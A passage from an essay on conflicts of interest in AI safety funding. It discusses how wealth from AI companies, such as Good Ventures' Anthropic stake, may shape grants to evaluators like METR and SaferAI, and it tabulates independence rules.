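Effective altruists face criticism from the left too. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes the movement for claiming to care about distant strangers while giving more and more of its money to its own members. Some of this is hard to avoid in a young field, where most people with relevant experience already know one another. Ford's first arms control grants also went to a small circle. But funding a small circle increases the risk of selection, because friends of the funder are more likely to share its assumptions.

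### When AI wealth pays for scrutiny

The newer worry is that people who got rich from AI companies will pay for the experts who judge those companies. In February 2026 Anthropic recommended that large AI developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and said the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, wrote that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" to nonprofits that might do such reviews. Karnofsky is himself an example of the close ties between philanthropy and AI companies. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders.

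The commentator Bass (2026) goes further and claims that METR, which evaluates AI models, is effectively "on Anthropic's payroll". According to Bass, Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares that grew in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and organisations that fund METR depend on Good Ventures. Bass concludes that METR can't risk harming Anthropic.

If the figures are right, Good Ventures has a large financial interest in Anthropic's success. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost it $770 million, about three-quarters of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and biosecurity in 2026. Moskovitz and Tuna no longer profit personally from their stake, but the foundation still has an interest in it.

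Even so, "payroll" is the wrong word. METR refuses money from AI companies, so for a foundation's shares to influence a report, a METR employee would have to soften it in the hope of protecting the share price, and with it the foundation's budget and a future grant. The shares are much more likely to affect which groups get money. A funder that has made money on Anthropic shares may find it easier to believe that careful companies can build advanced AI safely. It would then prefer evaluators who work with the companies to campaigners who want to stop them. But it might have bought the shares because it already believed this, in which case they would not have caused the preference.

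Jaan Tallinn is in a similar position. According to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' safety practices. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round, of $124 million, and is an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its rating method and other matters. The article acknowledges that three downgrades suggest the ratings are not simply friendly, but argues that the arrangement is wrong regardless of the ratings.

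The arrangement should be disclosed, and according to the article, SaferAI has no published policy on conflicts of interest. But Tallinn also funds work on speed limits and off-switches for AI, which could cost Anthropic a great deal. A donor's investments are therefore a poor guide to what the donor will fund.

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest, because it controls OpenAI and an OpenAI co-founder runs the foundation's programme on AI risks. Without a published list of the foundation's grants, outsiders can't check whether any went to people who evaluate OpenAI's models.

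Stan sums up the general problem by calling independent scrutiny "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If those valuations crashed, evaluators' budgets would shrink just when companies might be most tempted to save money on safety.

### What the safeguards leave out

Some organisations have adopted rules to protect their independence, and METR's are among the strictest. It takes no money from AI companies, their executives or, as it told Transformer, "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It says it has usually been stricter in practice and has turned down donations.

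Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. It will now give the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a stake, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

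Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers its staff and requires those who investigate grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least yearly. Depending on the conflict, the legal team may tell other approvers about it, bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant.

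| Organisation | Rule | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with on major risk decisions | Foundations that own AI shares; ordinary employees of AI companies, unless METR's stricter practice excludes them |
| Astralis Foundation | No money from major AI companies, their employees, governments or political parties active in AI policy | Outside investors in AI companies and former employees, whom the published summary does not mention |
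| Coefficient Giving, investments | Gives away shares from its future investments in AI and biosecurity companies | Shares that Good Ventures or its donors already hold; any exceptions to the default |
| Coefficient Giving, staff | Staff disclose personal ties and may have to step aside; they may not trade in shares on a restricted list | The donors' own investments |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | No money from companies that develop the most advanced AI or, at present, from their employees | Foundations with AI shares |

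The most important gap is in the share rule, which leaves out the Anthropic stake that prompted much of the criticism. Good Ventures could sell that stake. This would leave less money for AI safety if Anthropic keeps growing, but it would also make the field's funding less dependent on one company.

Other groups have looser rules or no published ones. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policies on gifts from those companies' employees. Transformer, which reported this, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

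All these rules concern financial interests. A donor with no AI shares could still fund only the researchers it agreed with, and grantees could still be afraid to criticise it. No one seems to have interviewed AI safety researchers about self-censorship, as Egeland and Pelopidas did with nuclear analysts. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publicly withdrew a grant recommendation because it found the recipient's public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". A funder is entitled to make that choice, but other applicants will have noticed that they can lose a grant over what they say in public. Anonymous interviews would be the best way to find out whether they now say less.
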